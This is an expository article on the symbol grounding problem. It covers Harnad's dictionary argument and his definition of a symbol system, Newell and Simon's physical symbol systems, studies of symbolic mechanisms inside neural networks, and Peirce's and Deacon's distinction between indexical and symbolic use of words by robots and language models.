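# Symbol grounding in language-learning agents: indexical and symbolic use of words

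## The symbol grounding problem and the agents it concerns

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a machine's words can be about things in the world for the machine itself, not only for the people who read or hear them. It is studied in cognitive science, the philosophy of mind and artificial intelligence, and concerns any artificial system that uses language, from a robot that uses a dozen nouns to a large language model.

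A teacher shows a robot a ball, says "ball", and repeats this with other balls until the robot says the word whenever a ball comes into view and stays silent for cups and shoes. People in the room understand the word, but they would also understand a sticker with "ball" printed on it, which is connected to balls only through its readers. The robot's camera and training connect its word to balls whether or not anyone is listening. It is much less clear that "ball" means ball to the robot. The word might work like the beep of a smoke alarm, which also goes off in the presence of the right thing. To tell the difference, one would have to test whether the robot can also find a ball on request, use "ball" about a ball in another room, or cope with "no ball" the first time it hears the phrase.

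The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) gave the question its standard form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. He was challenging the theory that thinking consists of symbol manipulation of the kind a computer program performs. In this computational sense, a "symbol" is an arbitrary token that rules handle by its form alone, and a *token* is a single physical or digital occurrence, such as one mark on paper or one event in a computer. (In semiotics, the study of signs, a symbol is instead a sign that refers by convention.) In an encyclopedia entry with the same title, Harnad (2003) gives the example of a desk calculator, which turns "1 + 1" into "2" by rules about the shapes of numerals. The result holds for apples and for coins, but only the person using the calculator connects it with either. Harnad wanted to know how the interpretation of such a system could belong to the system,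 when it seems to be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

A word's *referent* is the thing it is about. Two expressions can have the same referent but different meanings, as "Tony Blair" and "the UK's current prime minister" did when Harnad wrote the encyclopedia entry. Harnad suggests that the meaning of a word, in a narrow sense, is whatever means someone has of picking out its referent. A person's head contains such means and a printed page does not, but whether a computer does is disputed. *Grounding* is the general term for whatever connects an agent's words to their referents without depending on an outside interpreter.

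### The dictionary argument

Harnad's best-known case for the problem is a thought experiment in which someone has to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up the word for zebra and finds the characters for "striped" and "horse", which are just as opaque. Looking up "horse" leads to another row of characters, which the learner must look up in turn. Harnad calls this search a merry-go-round because it leads only from characters to other characters.

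For an adult who already speaks another language, the task is very hard but not impossible. Codebreakers and scholars of dead scripts have done something like it, using their first language, their experience of the world, word-frequency statistics and good guesses about what an ancient culture would have written down. In Harnad's harder version, the learner must acquire Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone. He thinks this is impossible, and that any program with only symbols to work with is in the same situation. He also thinks more text would not help, and in a footnote he extends his conclusion to a learner who has the whole of Chinese literature. He presents the argument as a companion to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers Chinese messages by following rules without knowing any Chinese.

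Large language models learn from roughly the kind of input that footnote describes, and they use words very well. In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) admits he is surprised by what ChatGPT can do but still holds that it does not understand words, because it has no direct sensorimotor link between them and their referents. Good performance alone does not refute the dictionary argument, which is about meaning. Harnad granted in 1990 that if symbol manipulation alone produced all the intelligent behavior engineers wanted, they would have no reason to demand intrinsic meaning as well. He also suspected that ungrounded programs would keep making absurd mistakes, but that suspicion has held up less well.

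Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues (2014) describe the merry-go-round exactly in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, which treats real dictionaries as directed graphs. Each word is a point, and an arrow runs from word *u* to word *v* if *u* occurs in the definition of *v*. In a complete dictionary every word has a definition, so every point has at least one incoming arrow. A walk backwards along the arrows, from a word to one of the words that define it, can therefore always continue. Because the dictionary is finite, the walk must eventually return to a word it has already passed, so every complete dictionary contains circles. If "big" is defined as "large" and "large" as "big", a learner who knows neither word cannot learn either by looking it up.

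A learner can escape this circularity by already knowing some words. Let *U* be the set of words that the learner already knows. A further word is *definable* from *U* if each word in its definition is either in *U* or is itself definable from *U*. If everything outside *U* is definable from it, then *U* is a *grounding set*. This happens exactly when *U* contains at least one word from every circle in the graph. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues looked for the smallest such sets. For two learners' dictionaries, Cambridge and Longman, they found minimal sets of 373 and 452 words. For the much larger Merriam-Webster and WordNet, where the computation is too heavy to finish, they found nearly minimal sets of 1,396 and 1,094 words. Each set contains about 1 to 1.5 percent of the words in its graph. The calculation ignores grammar, word order and all but the first sense of each word. It also leaves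 out function words such as "if", which, as Harnad remarks, one cannot point to. This omission is reasonable because these words have no referents to connect with.

So a learner needs little help from outside the dictionary, at least by word count. More than half of the words in each minimal set that the group describes come from what they call the Core, a large block of words that all lead to one another by definition. People learn Core words early and use them often, but rate them as less concrete than the words just around the Core, and the Core words in the minimal sets are less concrete still. The few hundred words in a minimal set are therefore not simply a list of things to point at. The result helps show how many words need grounding, but leaves open how a learner with a camera and hands would ground them.

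### Names first, then descriptions

Harnad proposes sensory experience as the outside help, and his 1990 proposal builds on it in three steps. He starts with two human abilities, using horses as the example. People can *discriminate*, which means telling two horses apart and judging how alike they are. They can also *identify*, which means calling a horse a horse and not a mule or a donkey.

Harnad proposes *iconic representations* for discrimination. These are internal analog copies of what an object projects onto the senses, such as the shapes that a horse casts on the retina from various angles. To compare two inputs, the system lays one copy over the other and registers the mismatch. It can do this without naming or identifying the objects.

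Copies are not enough for identification, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. They do not mark where views of horses end and views of mules begin. Harnad therefore adds *categorical representations*, which keep only the features of the copy that reliably distinguish members of a category from things a learner might confuse with them. Some of the detectors for these features may be innate, but most have to be learned. The learner tries out a name, gets feedback on whether it was right, and adjusts. Harnad thought a neural network was a natural mechanism for this. The learner ends up using the name "horse" for horses but not for donkeys.

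The robot with the ball has reached this stage, which Harnad thinks amounts to little. He calls a stock of such names "an inert taxonomy", and "horse" is so far only a response that the learner reliably makes when a horse is there. An observer who translates it as "this is a horse" has added the "this", the "a" and above all the "is", none of which correspond to anything the learner can do. In the terms of the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, the word may be no more than an *index*, a sign really connected to its object, as smoke is to fire.

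Only the last step, to *symbolic representations*, changes this. Suppose that the learner has "horse" and "stripes", each with its own detector. Then it can take in a new word by description:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

The learner has never seen a zebra but could pick one out at first sight, because the description relies on two detectors that it already has. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from the words in its definition, and further definitions can build on "zebra" in turn. Words are defined by other words, as in a dictionary, but the definitions are not circular because they lead back to words grounded in detectors. Harnad adds that the learner also needs some logical words, such as "not", "and" and "all". He does not insist that "horse" is one of the basic words, only that some words must be. A detector can also be provisional. People who learned "gold" from shiny yellow metal had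 to revise their idea of it once they came across fool's gold, but the rough version was good enough to start from.

Sensory copies and feature detectors yield names. Names form a symbol system only when they combine by rule into descriptions that have a systematic interpretation (Harnad's full list of conditions for a symbol system has eight items). Harnad writes that this takes "merely" the stringing together of grounded names into propositions. But while he suggests a mechanism for learning categories, he suggests none for how a learner comes to combine its names and to treat the combination as a description of something. A robot could have a hundred reliable names and still have only a hundred separate responses. The central question about artificial agents' use of words is whether they have moved from separate names to a symbol system, and what it takes to show that they have.

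The lower steps are disputed too. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) object that linking a word to a sensory representation ties one representation to another without explaining what ties the sensory representation to the world. Harnad regards that connection as plainly causal, made through light, sensors and the learner's history with the object.

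### Robots, simulated agents and language models

Harnad's 1990 paper is purely theoretical. Since then, researchers have built many kinds of agents that use words. These agents differ in where their words come from and in how much *sensorimotor experience* underlies them. The term means an agent's sensor readings and movements over time, and does not imply that the agent feels anything.

Robots and other camera-equipped systems that learn words from people are closest to the example with the ball. Rasheed and Amin (2016) review several of them in *Developmental and Evolutionary Lexicon Acquisition in Cognitive Agents/Robots with Grounding Principle*. One of the earliest, CELL, learned to split recordings of infant-directed speech into words and link the words to colors and shapes in its camera images. It could do this only with a single object in view, so it never had to work out which of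 several things the speaker meant, which children have to do throughout the day.

Other agents are simulated. A program controls a creature in a virtual world, where it may forage for food, imitate a teacher or play a game with other agents. Simulation is cheap and lets the researcher control everything the agent meets, but the virtual world is much tidier than a real one. Much of this work uses *language games*, recurring interactions in which agents use words to get something done. In the guessing game that Rasheed and Amin describe, a speaker names an object in the scene, a hearer guesses which one, and the speaker corrects a wrong guess. Over many rounds, a population can settle on a shared vocabulary that no human taught it. Physical robots play such games too. In one experiment, Sony's QRIO humanoids asked each other to take up bodily postures and gradually developed words for them.

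Large language models start from the opposite direction, with an enormous amount of text and no experience of anything else. They process text in units that are also called "tokens", which are words, punctuation marks or parts of words such as "-ing". The model represents each unit as a vector, a long list of numbers, and learns by predicting the next unit from those before it. Units that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Vision-language models also learn from images with captions, so that a photograph of a dog and the sentence "a dog on a lawn" get similar vectors. Vision-language-action models, such as Google's RT-2, control a robot's body by turning camera images and verbal instructions into movements.

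A robot with a language model inside it may look much like a robot that learned "ball" from a teacher, but Farkaš, Vavrečka and Wermter (2025), in *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?*, point out that the two acquire words in a different order. In developmental robotics, which models robot learning on child development, words are connected with perception and action from the beginning, and concrete words come before abstract ones. A language model learns "ball" and "democracy" in the same way and at the same time, from text, and any link to cameras and motors comes later. Farkaš and colleagues think this order is an obstacle to human-like understanding. Their argument relies on how children learn, and a machine might reach the same understanding in another way. Still, the difference in order affects what remains to be shown about each agent.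 The taught robot connects "ball" with balls but may lack a system of relations between words, whereas the language model has an immense system of such relations, and it is an open question what connects that system to the world.

Both kinds of agent also hold conversations, where "grounding" has a second sense. Psychologists of language use it for what speakers do to make sure they have understood each other. A robot that asks "the red one?" before it picks up a ball is grounding the request in this sense, and it could do so even if its words had no connection to balls. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish this communicative grounding from the link between words and the world, but note that the two affect each other. If the robot's detector for "ball" also responds to oranges, the teacher and the robot use the word for different sets of things, and they may need a conversation to find that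 out.

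## What makes a set of tokens a symbol system

Whether a robot's words form a symbol system depends on what counts as one, and Harnad has an exact definition. He pieced it together from founders of the theory of computation, such as Alan Turing and Kurt Gödel, and from later defenders of the view that thinking is computation. "Symbol" has its computational sense here. A symbol system must meet eight conditions:

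1. It contains arbitrary physical tokens.
2. Explicit rules govern what happens to the tokens.
3. The rules are themselves tokens or strings of tokens.
4. The rules respond only to the shapes of the tokens, never to their meanings.
5. The rules combine tokens and recombine them.
6. Some tokens are atomic, which means that they have no smaller tokens as parts.
7. There are also composite strings of atomic tokens.
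8. An interpreter can assign meanings systematically to the whole system, including the strings, the rules and every manipulation.

A computer running an algebra program meets all eight criteria. It stores its rules in memory as strings, and it can turn *x* + *x* into 2*x* whatever *x* stands for.

A thermostat is not a symbol system. It turns a furnace on below 70 degrees and off above 70, so an observer can describe it as following a rule, but the thermostat contains no such rule, only hardware that reacts to heat. Harnad takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein the distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with one. A rule that a system follows, in this sense, is a string with parts, and it belongs to a larger system that is interpretable as a whole. A single interpretable piece is not enough, because "being symbolic is a systematic property".

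### Designation and interpretation

Harnad's last condition lets anyone supply the interpretation, including an outsider. An older definition depends partly on what the machine itself can do with the things its expressions stand for. Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, defines a *physical symbol system* as a machine that produces a changing collection of expressions. An expression consists of tokens in some physical relation, such as being side by side. The machine has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions.

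An expression *designates* an object if the machine, given the expression, can "affect the object itself or behave in ways dependent on the object". A file name designates a file because a computer given the name can open or erase the file. Some expressions designate processes. The machine *interprets* such an expression if it can carry out the process when given the expression, as a computer does with the command "delete".

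Newell and Simon add five requirements. A symbol may designate any expression, and some expression designates each process the machine can carry out. The machine can create any expression and change it in any way. Expressions last until the machine changes or deletes them, and there is practically no limit to how many it can hold. All general-purpose computers come close to meeting these requirements. According to the *physical symbol system hypothesis*, a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient ...". If that is true, analysis will show that every system with general intelligence is a physical symbol system, and any large enough physical symbol system could be intelligent if organized the right way. Newell and Simon present the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false.

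A machine can meet all five requirements without designating anything outside itself. A database can store, copy and sort the expression "ball" without being able to act on a ball or respond to one. So a full physical symbol system can still have the grounding problem.

### A robot with four words

Suppose a robot has the words "ball", "cup", "give" and "push". It stores one sensor pattern for each word and says the word when its sensor readings match the pattern. The patterns for "ball" and "cup" are shapes. The pattern for "push" is a hand moving something along a table, and the pattern for "give" is something passing from one hand to another.

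This robot meets two of Harnad's eight conditions. Its words are arbitrary, since the robot would work just as well if "ball" and "cup" swapped places throughout. They are also atomic, because none of them contains another.

The robot does not meet the other six. It has no explicit rules, and therefore none made of tokens. Its behavior fits the description "say 'ball' when the readings match the ball pattern", but no string of its words states this. Its onboard computer may well run on explicit rules, but those rules deal with numbers in memory. (Harnad makes a similar point about neural networks: a network does not become a symbol system just because a symbol system can simulate it.) The robot responds to the ball's shape, but nothing responds to the shapes of the words. Nor does the robot combine its words. It may say "push" and "ball" in quick succession when someone pushes a ball, but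 the order depends only on which pattern matches first. An observer can give each word a meaning, but the robot has no strings whose meanings depend on those of the words, so the interpretation is not systematic.

By Newell and Simon's definition, the robot's words do not even designate anything, because designation requires a link from the expression to the object. A ball makes the robot say "ball", but the robot does nothing when someone says "ball" to it.

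Now give the robot a microphone, a motor routine for each action, and one rule:

command = action word + object word

To carry out a command, the robot looks for something that matches the object word's pattern and runs the action word's routine on it. The action word must come first, so "push cup" is a command but "cup push" is not. *m* action words and *n* object words make *m* × *n* commands. If the robot learns "shoe", it can respond to "give shoe" and "push shoe" without training on either command.

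The robot now combines words into composite strings, and an interpreter can work out what each string means from its parts. "Cup" contributes the same thing to "give cup" as to "push cup". This is *compositionality*: the meaning of a combination depends on its parts and on how they are combined. An agent has the related property of *systematicity* if its ability to handle some combinations brings with it the ability to handle related ones. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* with the sentence "dogs chase cats". It would be odd to meet a person who understood this sentence but not "cats chase dogs". Human language is also *productive*, meaning speakers can produce and understand an unlimited number of new sentences. "It's raining" can go inside "she knows that it's raining", and that sentence can go inside another.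 The robot's rule cannot apply to its own output, so four words never give it more than four commands.

The words have also begun to designate. When the robot hears "cup" in a command, its behavior depends on the cup, and when it hears "push" it carries out a process, which Newell and Simon call interpretation. The robot is still far from a physical symbol system because it can't build expressions freely or rewrite the ones it has.

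The conditions about explicit rules are harder to settle. If an engineer has wired the rule into the circuits, the robot still only behaves in accordance with it. If the robot stores the rule as a string, along with strings such as "ball = object word", it seems to meet both conditions. But something has to apply the stored rule, and if that also needs a stored rule, the regress never ends. In a footnote, Harnad credits Paul Kube with suggesting that these two conditions may be too strong, because they might lead to such a regress and exclude some kinds of Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. A sensible reading ends the regress at the hardware, since every real computer has circuits that apply stored rules without consulting further ones.

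Manipulation by shape alone is a problem for Harnad's own proposal. The robot can recognize "give ball" as a command from the words alone, with no ball in sight. But suppose it refuses the command because its ball pattern fits only things too wide for its gripper. It is then responding to what balls are like, not just to the form of a word. Harnad welcomes this. He calls a grounded system a "dedicated" symbol system, in which the sensory representations behind the words constrain how they are manipulated, and he considers these constraints more basic than the formal ones. Yet in the same passage he says a grounded system should both meet the eight conditions and be able to discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. A dedicated system cannot meet the eight conditions if "shape alone" is taken literally. Harnad writes that he knows of no formal analysis of such systems,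 so it is unclear how far the condition would have to be relaxed.

### Formal computation and human language

The roboticists Taniguchi, Nagai and colleagues (2015), in *Symbol Emergence in Robotics*, argue that the definition describes the symbols of computer science and not those that people use. They use the AI researcher Luc Steels's distinction between "c-symbols", the tokens that programs manipulate, and "m-symbols", the meaningful symbols that the humanities and social sciences study. Human symbol systems are grounded, change over time, and are social, in that no individual's internal representations are the same as the system a community shares. The grounding problem is almost entirely about the first of these characteristics. Taniguchi and colleagues therefore call it ill-posed. It starts with a ready-made formal system that has to be attached to the world, but people don't come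 to have words that way.

Human language also fits the formal conditions only loosely. In *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence*, Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues (2021) point out that natural language is probably not strictly compositional, and that adults score only 70 to 90 percent on tests of compositional generalization, even in fairly simple domains.

Harnad argued in 1990 that none of the conditions is arbitrary, and that anyone who weakens them loses what looks like a natural category, along with its links to the theory of computation. He wrote that "symbolic" would then be a metaphor that probably differs from speaker to speaker. This is a good defense for his purpose, since a looser definition would have made the theory he was challenging harder to refute. But it does not show that people's own words meet the conditions. English speakers put adjectives before nouns but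 cannot state most of their grammar, and whether the brain contains explicit rules of grammar is in dispute. An artificial agent could fail the conditions about explicit rules and still use words as people do.

### Symbols for an interpreter

Santoro and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind start from the semiotic sense of "symbol", in which a symbol refers to something by convention. A flag, for example, stands for a particular country because people agree that it does, not because of its physical properties. On this view, a thing is a symbol only to an interpreter, so it makes little sense to search a machine for symbols, but researchers can examine how the machine behaves toward conventions of meaning.

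They give six criteria for symbolic behavior. It is *receptive* if the agent can take up existing conventions, for example by learning a word from a definition. It is *constructive* if the agent can form new ones, as biologists did when they introduced "gene". It is *embedded* if the agent's use of one symbol reflects that symbol's place among the others, and *malleable* if the agent can change a meaning when there is reason to, as mathematicians did when they extended "number" to the complex numbers. It is *meaningful* if the agent uses meanings in its reasoning and can convey why a step is justified. Finally, it is *graded* because an agent can meet each of the other criteria to varying degrees.

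By these standards, the four-word robot is slightly receptive if it learned its words from a teacher. The combination rule also makes its words slightly embedded, because its response to "cup" now depends on the word before. It shows no sign of constructing or changing a convention. Santoro and colleagues judged the language models of 2021 to be receptive and, when prompted, somewhat constructive, but found little evidence that they would change a meaning to achieve a goal. Models have changed greatly since then, so that judgment is now mainly of historical interest.

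Santoro and colleagues disagree with Harnad partly about what it means for a system to be interpretable. They cite his last condition to support their view that a system must itself understand the principles by which it manipulates symbols. But an outsider's interpretation is enough to meet that condition, which is why Harnad can say that a symbol system might be completely ungrounded. He regards a theorem-proving program as a symbol system whose meanings are in its users' heads, while Santoro and colleagues hold that only the users have symbols. Santoro and colleagues' approach fits human language better, but it sets no threshold. They admit that many animals can learn a word-like association, so a robot that can do very little can still score above zero on receptiveness.

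### Symbol-like structure inside neural networks

A neural network stores its knowledge as connection strengths rather than as a list of rules. In 1990 Harnad agreed with the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn that networks were not symbol systems, because their patterns of connections did not break down into parts that could recombine. Networks have since become much more systematic without anyone writing rules into them.

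The variety of the training data is part of the explanation. A network trained on only a few combinations of words can memorize them. Memorizing works badly when there are a great many combinations, with the same words in different positions, so training tends to produce connection strengths that process a word separately from its position. Griffiths and colleagues stress that systematic data alone has often not been enough. Larger scale helps, and so does *meta-learning*, in which a network is trained on a long series of small learning problems that each require new combinations. They suggest that a symbolic description can be correct about the problem a network solves even if the network's internal process only approximates that description. Because the process is approximate, a change in spelling or capitalization can alter a language model's response in ways that no rule would predict.

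In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for symbolic mechanisms inside the language model Llama3-70B. They gave it two complete sequences of arbitrary text units and a third to finish. For example, after "lamp fox lamp" and "river tin river", the model should continue "cloud pen" with "cloud", because the pattern is ABA. If the pattern were ABB, the answer would be "pen". The model was right 95 percent of the time, and it could not have relied on which words usually occur together.

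Yang and colleagues traced this ability to three groups of attention heads, which are components that pass information between positions in the text. Heads in the early layers mark a word with its role, A or B, according to which earlier word it repeats. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and heads in the late layers look up the word that fills it. To check this, they wrote pairs of prompts in which the same word played A in one and B in the other. Copying the activity of the role-marking heads from one prompt to the other made the model more likely to give the other pattern's answer. When they disabled the most important heads, the probability of a correct answer soon fell to zero. They had to disable nearly all of the least important heads in the same layers to get the same effect. The roles are not perfectly abstract, because the heads' activity also carries traces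 of the particular word.

To study what leads a network to separate roles from words, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on a similar task. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between ABA and ABB examples, added it to a network's activity as it processed an ABA prompt, and counted how often the network switched to the ABB answer. They also did the reverse. The share of switches, or *flip rate*, measures how much the network relies on roles that are independent of particular words.

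In one experiment, half the words appeared only as A during training and half only as B. The networks still did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but the flip rate was near zero, compared with 98 percent when any word could play either role. They had learned which words appear as A and which as B. When Li and Webb reversed the roles at test time, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, although networks with a much larger vocabulary coped. Architecture mattered much less, and even a plain network without attention heads reached a flip rate of 100 percent in all five runs. These small networks reproduced only the role-marking part of what Yang and colleagues had found, and applied the pattern by a different mechanism.

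The four-word robot has the same kind of vocabulary as the networks with the low flip rate, because "ball" is always an object word and "give" is always an action word. A network that learned the robot's commands from examples might carry out all of them correctly without representing "object" as a role.

A symbol system must also bind each word to its role. If a network represented a sentence by simply adding up the vectors for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out the same. One scheme that avoids this pairs the vector *f* for each word with a vector *r* for its role:

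*E* = *W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *b*

The tensor product, ⊗, multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and *W* and *b* stretch and shift the sum. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary networks learn this scheme without being designed to. They fitted the formula to a network's internal vectors, replaced them with the formula's vectors, and checked whether the network still gave the right output. Small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters still gave the right output at least 97 percent of the time on average. A formula without roles did badly on these tasks but well on alphabetizing the letters, where their original order doesn't matter.

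The formula also closely approximated the representations in seven large language models. McCoy and colleagues could edit the role of one word in a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and make the model behave as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The formula also worked for a word in a role it never had in the examples used to fit the formula, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. This is good evidence of systematicity inside the network. But the researchers had to propose the roles in advance, and the formula describes the structure of the vectors without explaining how the network produces them.

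Perceptual training may also affect how models bind items together. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), text-only models relied mainly on an item's place in the sequence, which tends to fail on sequences longer than those in training. Image-trained models shifted to a symbolic mechanism.

Harnad's 1990 conclusion no longer holds for networks like these, because they do have parts that recombine. But nobody has shown that they contain explicit rules in the form of tokens. Researchers disagree about what this means for theories of the mind. Yang and colleagues see support for the old claim that human-like reasoning needs some form of symbol processing, innate or learned. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that systematic behavior is no longer good evidence of symbols in the mind, since networks that do not start out with symbols also behave systematically.

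### What the definitions imply for grounded words

Under Harnad's definition, grounding a word is separate from making it part of a symbol system. The robot with four unconnected words has grounded them but has no symbol system. A network that completes ABA patterns has much of what a symbol system requires but lacks grounding, since its words need not refer to anything. A robot with four words and a rule for combining them is closer to having a symbol system than one with a hundred unconnected names.

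Newell and Simon's definition is less useful for classifying robots, because nearly every robot has a general-purpose computer on board and so already contains a physical symbol system. The definition becomes informative when applied to a robot's words instead of its software. A word that the robot only says when a ball is present designates nothing for the robot, but it comes to designate balls once hearing it enables the robot to find one.

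For Santoro and colleagues, a word becomes more of a symbol to a robot as the robot comes to treat the link between word and object as an agreement, for example by accepting a new name for the same object or proposing one. A sensor pattern that reliably triggers the right word is not yet a reason to call the word a symbol. The teacher chose "ball" by convention, but the robot may produce the word only as an effect of sensing a ball.

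## Index and symbol: two ways a word can refer

When a teacher and a robot both say "ball" about the same ball, the word may refer to it differently for each of them. The usual terms for this difference, "index" and "symbol", come from Peirce's theory of signs, and this section uses "symbol" in its semiotic sense.

### Peirce's three kinds of sign

Peirce thought that reference always involves a sign, an object and an *interpretant*, which is the effect the sign has on whoever interprets it. If a hiker sees smoke behind a hill and thinks of a fire, the smoke is the sign, the fire is the object and the hiker's thought is the interpretant. An interpretant can also be an action. Sonesson (2006), in *The meaning of meaning in biology and cognitive science*, gives the example of vervet monkeys, which respond to different alarm calls by climbing a tree, leaving it or peering into the bushes. If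 climbing a tree can be an interpretant, so can the movement of a robot's arm.

Peirce distinguished three kinds of connection between a sign and its object, which *Why Peirce matters* (de Villiers, 2007) illustrates with examples. An *icon* resembles its object. A statue of a mythical creature is an icon, and it would have the same shape whether or not the creature existed. An *index* has a real connection with its object, either because the object causes it or because the two occur together in space or time. A thermometer is an index of the temperature around it, because its reading depends on that temperature whether or not anyone looks. A *symbol* stands for its object by convention. Written notes do not sound like the music they stand for, so people must know the convention to read them.

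Peirce counted all words as symbols, so "ball" is a symbol of English no matter who says it. But the word may not work as a symbol for a particular user. De Villiers stresses that for Peirce nothing in a sign itself determines how it refers, and that the same sign can work as an icon, an index or a symbol, depending on the context and the interpreter. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon (2022), in *Steps to a semiotic cognitive neuroscience*, gives the example of smoke, which can look like a cloud, indicate a fire or signal the election of a pope.

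### Deacon's hierarchy

In *The Symbolic Species* (1997), a book about how language and the human brain evolved together, Deacon turned Peirce's classification into a hierarchy of abilities. An interpreter must be able to use icons before it can use indices, and indices before it can use symbols.

For Deacon, interpreting one thing as an icon of another requires little more than not telling them apart, as when a color-blind person mistakes an unripe fruit for a ripe one. A learner that treats today's "ball" as the same sound as yesterday's is already interpreting iconically.

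An index requires two layers of likeness. Deacon describes a traveler who sees a windsock for the first time, through a window. The stretched cloth reminds her of flags she has seen, and her memories of those flags are alike in that the wind was blowing each time. When she notices this second likeness, she can tell that it is windy outside without feeling the wind. "Ball" can come to indicate a ball in the same way. The sound resembles sounds the learner has heard before, and those earlier occasions were alike in that a ball was present, so the learner expects a ball now.

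A symbol depends in turn on relations among indices. In a 2001 paper on simulating the evolution of language, Cangelosi shows the difference in three diagrams. Each has a row of words above a row of objects (strictly, the agent's categories for objects). The words, which come from the ape experiments that Deacon also relies on, include "banana", "orange", "juice", "give" and "pour". The first diagram has lines only between words and objects, so each word is an index. The second adds lines between words, linking "give" to "banana" and "orange", and "pour" to "juice". The third has only lines between words, like the dictionary in Harnad's thought experiment. Deacon's symbols belong in the second diagram because they are related to other words and those relations rest on links to objects.

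### How a learner changes strategy

A learner cannot get from the first diagram to the second just by collecting more word–object links. According to Deacon, it has to change how it remembers words. A simple association lasts only while the pairing is fairly reliable, and it weakens when one thing keeps occurring without the other, which psychologists call *extinction*. People talk about absent things all the time, so words should be very prone to extinction. Yet even people with modest vocabularies know tens of thousands of words and do not regularly forget what they mean. Deacon's explanation is that people remember words through their links to other words. "Juice" keeps occurring near "pour" and "drink", even when there is no juice in the room.

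Relations between words also save memory. Suppose a learner has 40 object words, half for solid foods and half for drinks, and 20 action words, half of which go with foods and half with drinks. Of the 800 possible pairs, 400 are acceptable. A learner that stores pairs one at a time has to remember all 400, and it can hardly be taught every pair to avoid. If it discovers the two classes, it needs only the class of each of the 60 words and the rule that words combine within a class. It can then combine a new word for a drink with ten action words. De Villiers reports that Deacon therefore expects a threshold effect, in which the pattern is hard to find but new words are easy to add afterwards. To find the pattern, the learner has to hold back from the most obvious associations, those between words and objects, and attend to which words go together. Deacon also suggests that young children's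 poor memory for detail helps them, because it leaves them with the broad pattern.

Deacon therefore reverses Harnad's grounding problem. Babies start with signs that are already grounded, such as gestures and pointing. Their problem is to move from these to words, whose sounds give no clue to what they refer to, without losing the connection to the world. Deacon calls this "ungrounding". He thinks children manage it because the relations between words restore the clues that the individual sounds no longer give. In "red ball", for instance, "red" points to the word beside it.

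The memory explanation has weak points. Sonesson doubts that extinction works as Deacon assumes. People still expect rain from dark clouds after many dark days without rain, and a single experience can establish such a link. Deacon admits that saving memory does not explain why other animals exposed to language fail to make the same change. The explanation also does not apply to every machine. A robot that keeps a sensor pattern for each word in a file will not forget a word through disuse, so nothing pushes it to look for relations between words. A neural network with limited capacity is more like a child in this respect.

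Relations between words cannot replace links between words and objects. Knowing that "orange" goes with "give" does not help a learner tell an orange from a banana.

### The argument that an associated word is an index

Deacon's account supports an argument about the robot that has learned to connect "ball" with balls:

1. How a sign refers for an interpreter depends on what the interpreter relies on to get from the sign to its object.
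2. An interpreter that relies only on the two having occurred together is using the sign as an index.
3. The robot relies only on "ball" and balls having occurred together.
4. It makes no difference that the sound is arbitrary, or that English speakers agreed on it, because the robot does not rely on either fact.
5. A sign is a symbol for an interpreter only if the interpreter also relies on its relations to other signs.
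6. Therefore, "ball" is an index for the robot and not a symbol, although the teacher uses the same word as a symbol.

Premise 1 emphasizes the interpreter, which may seem to conflict with Peirce, whose indices have a real connection with their objects even when nobody interprets them. But speaking and hearing are different cases. When the robot says "ball", the ball has caused the word, through the camera and the training. People in the room can use the robot as they would use a thermometer, and for them the utterance is an index in Peirce's full sense. When the robot hears "ball", it is the interpreter, and whether the word is an index or a symbol for it depends on how it gets from the sound to the ball.

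Prem (2002), in *A Biosemiotic Framework for Artificial Autonomous Sign Users*, classifies a robot's signs by what connects them to their objects. An icon is connected to its object through the robot's own sensing, and an index through a causal law outside the robot. A symbol's connection is arbitrary and exists only through the robot's interactions with its surroundings and what those interactions achieve for the robot. This scheme does not clearly classify the word "ball". No law of nature ties the sound to balls, which suggests a symbol, but a teacher who reliably says "ball" on seeing one provides a causal connection outside the robot, which suggests an index. Deacon's question about what the robot relies on is harder to answer by observing the robot from outside, but it does distinguish the robot's use of the word from the teacher's.

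Premise 2 stretches Peirce's notion of an index a little. Peirce wrote, in a dictionary article that de Villiers quotes, that indices refer to individual things. The word "ball" applies to any ball. The conflict is mild, because each utterance can indicate the particular ball that is present even though the robot's habit covers all balls. Premise 3 is about one particular robot, and correct naming alone cannot establish it, since a robot with a rich system of words would also name balls correctly.

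A signal can be arbitrary without being a symbol. Deacon describes a rat that has learned to press a bar for water when a bell rings. The choice of a bell was arbitrary, since a light would have worked as well. But the rat uses the bell only as a sign that water is available, and this works because the bell and the water reliably occur together. A robot whose teacher says "ball" when there is a ball depends on the same kind of correlation, even though the word is arbitrary.

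A sign can be conventional without being a symbol. A typed smiley face is a conventional sign, but it refers by looking like a face. Deacon counts a military salute as a conventional index. He calls symbols "doubly conventional" because convention supplies both the sign and its connection with the object. The word "ball" is doubly conventional for the teacher. Convention helps the robot only by making the teacher's usage regular, and any other cause of the same regularity would have worked just as well.

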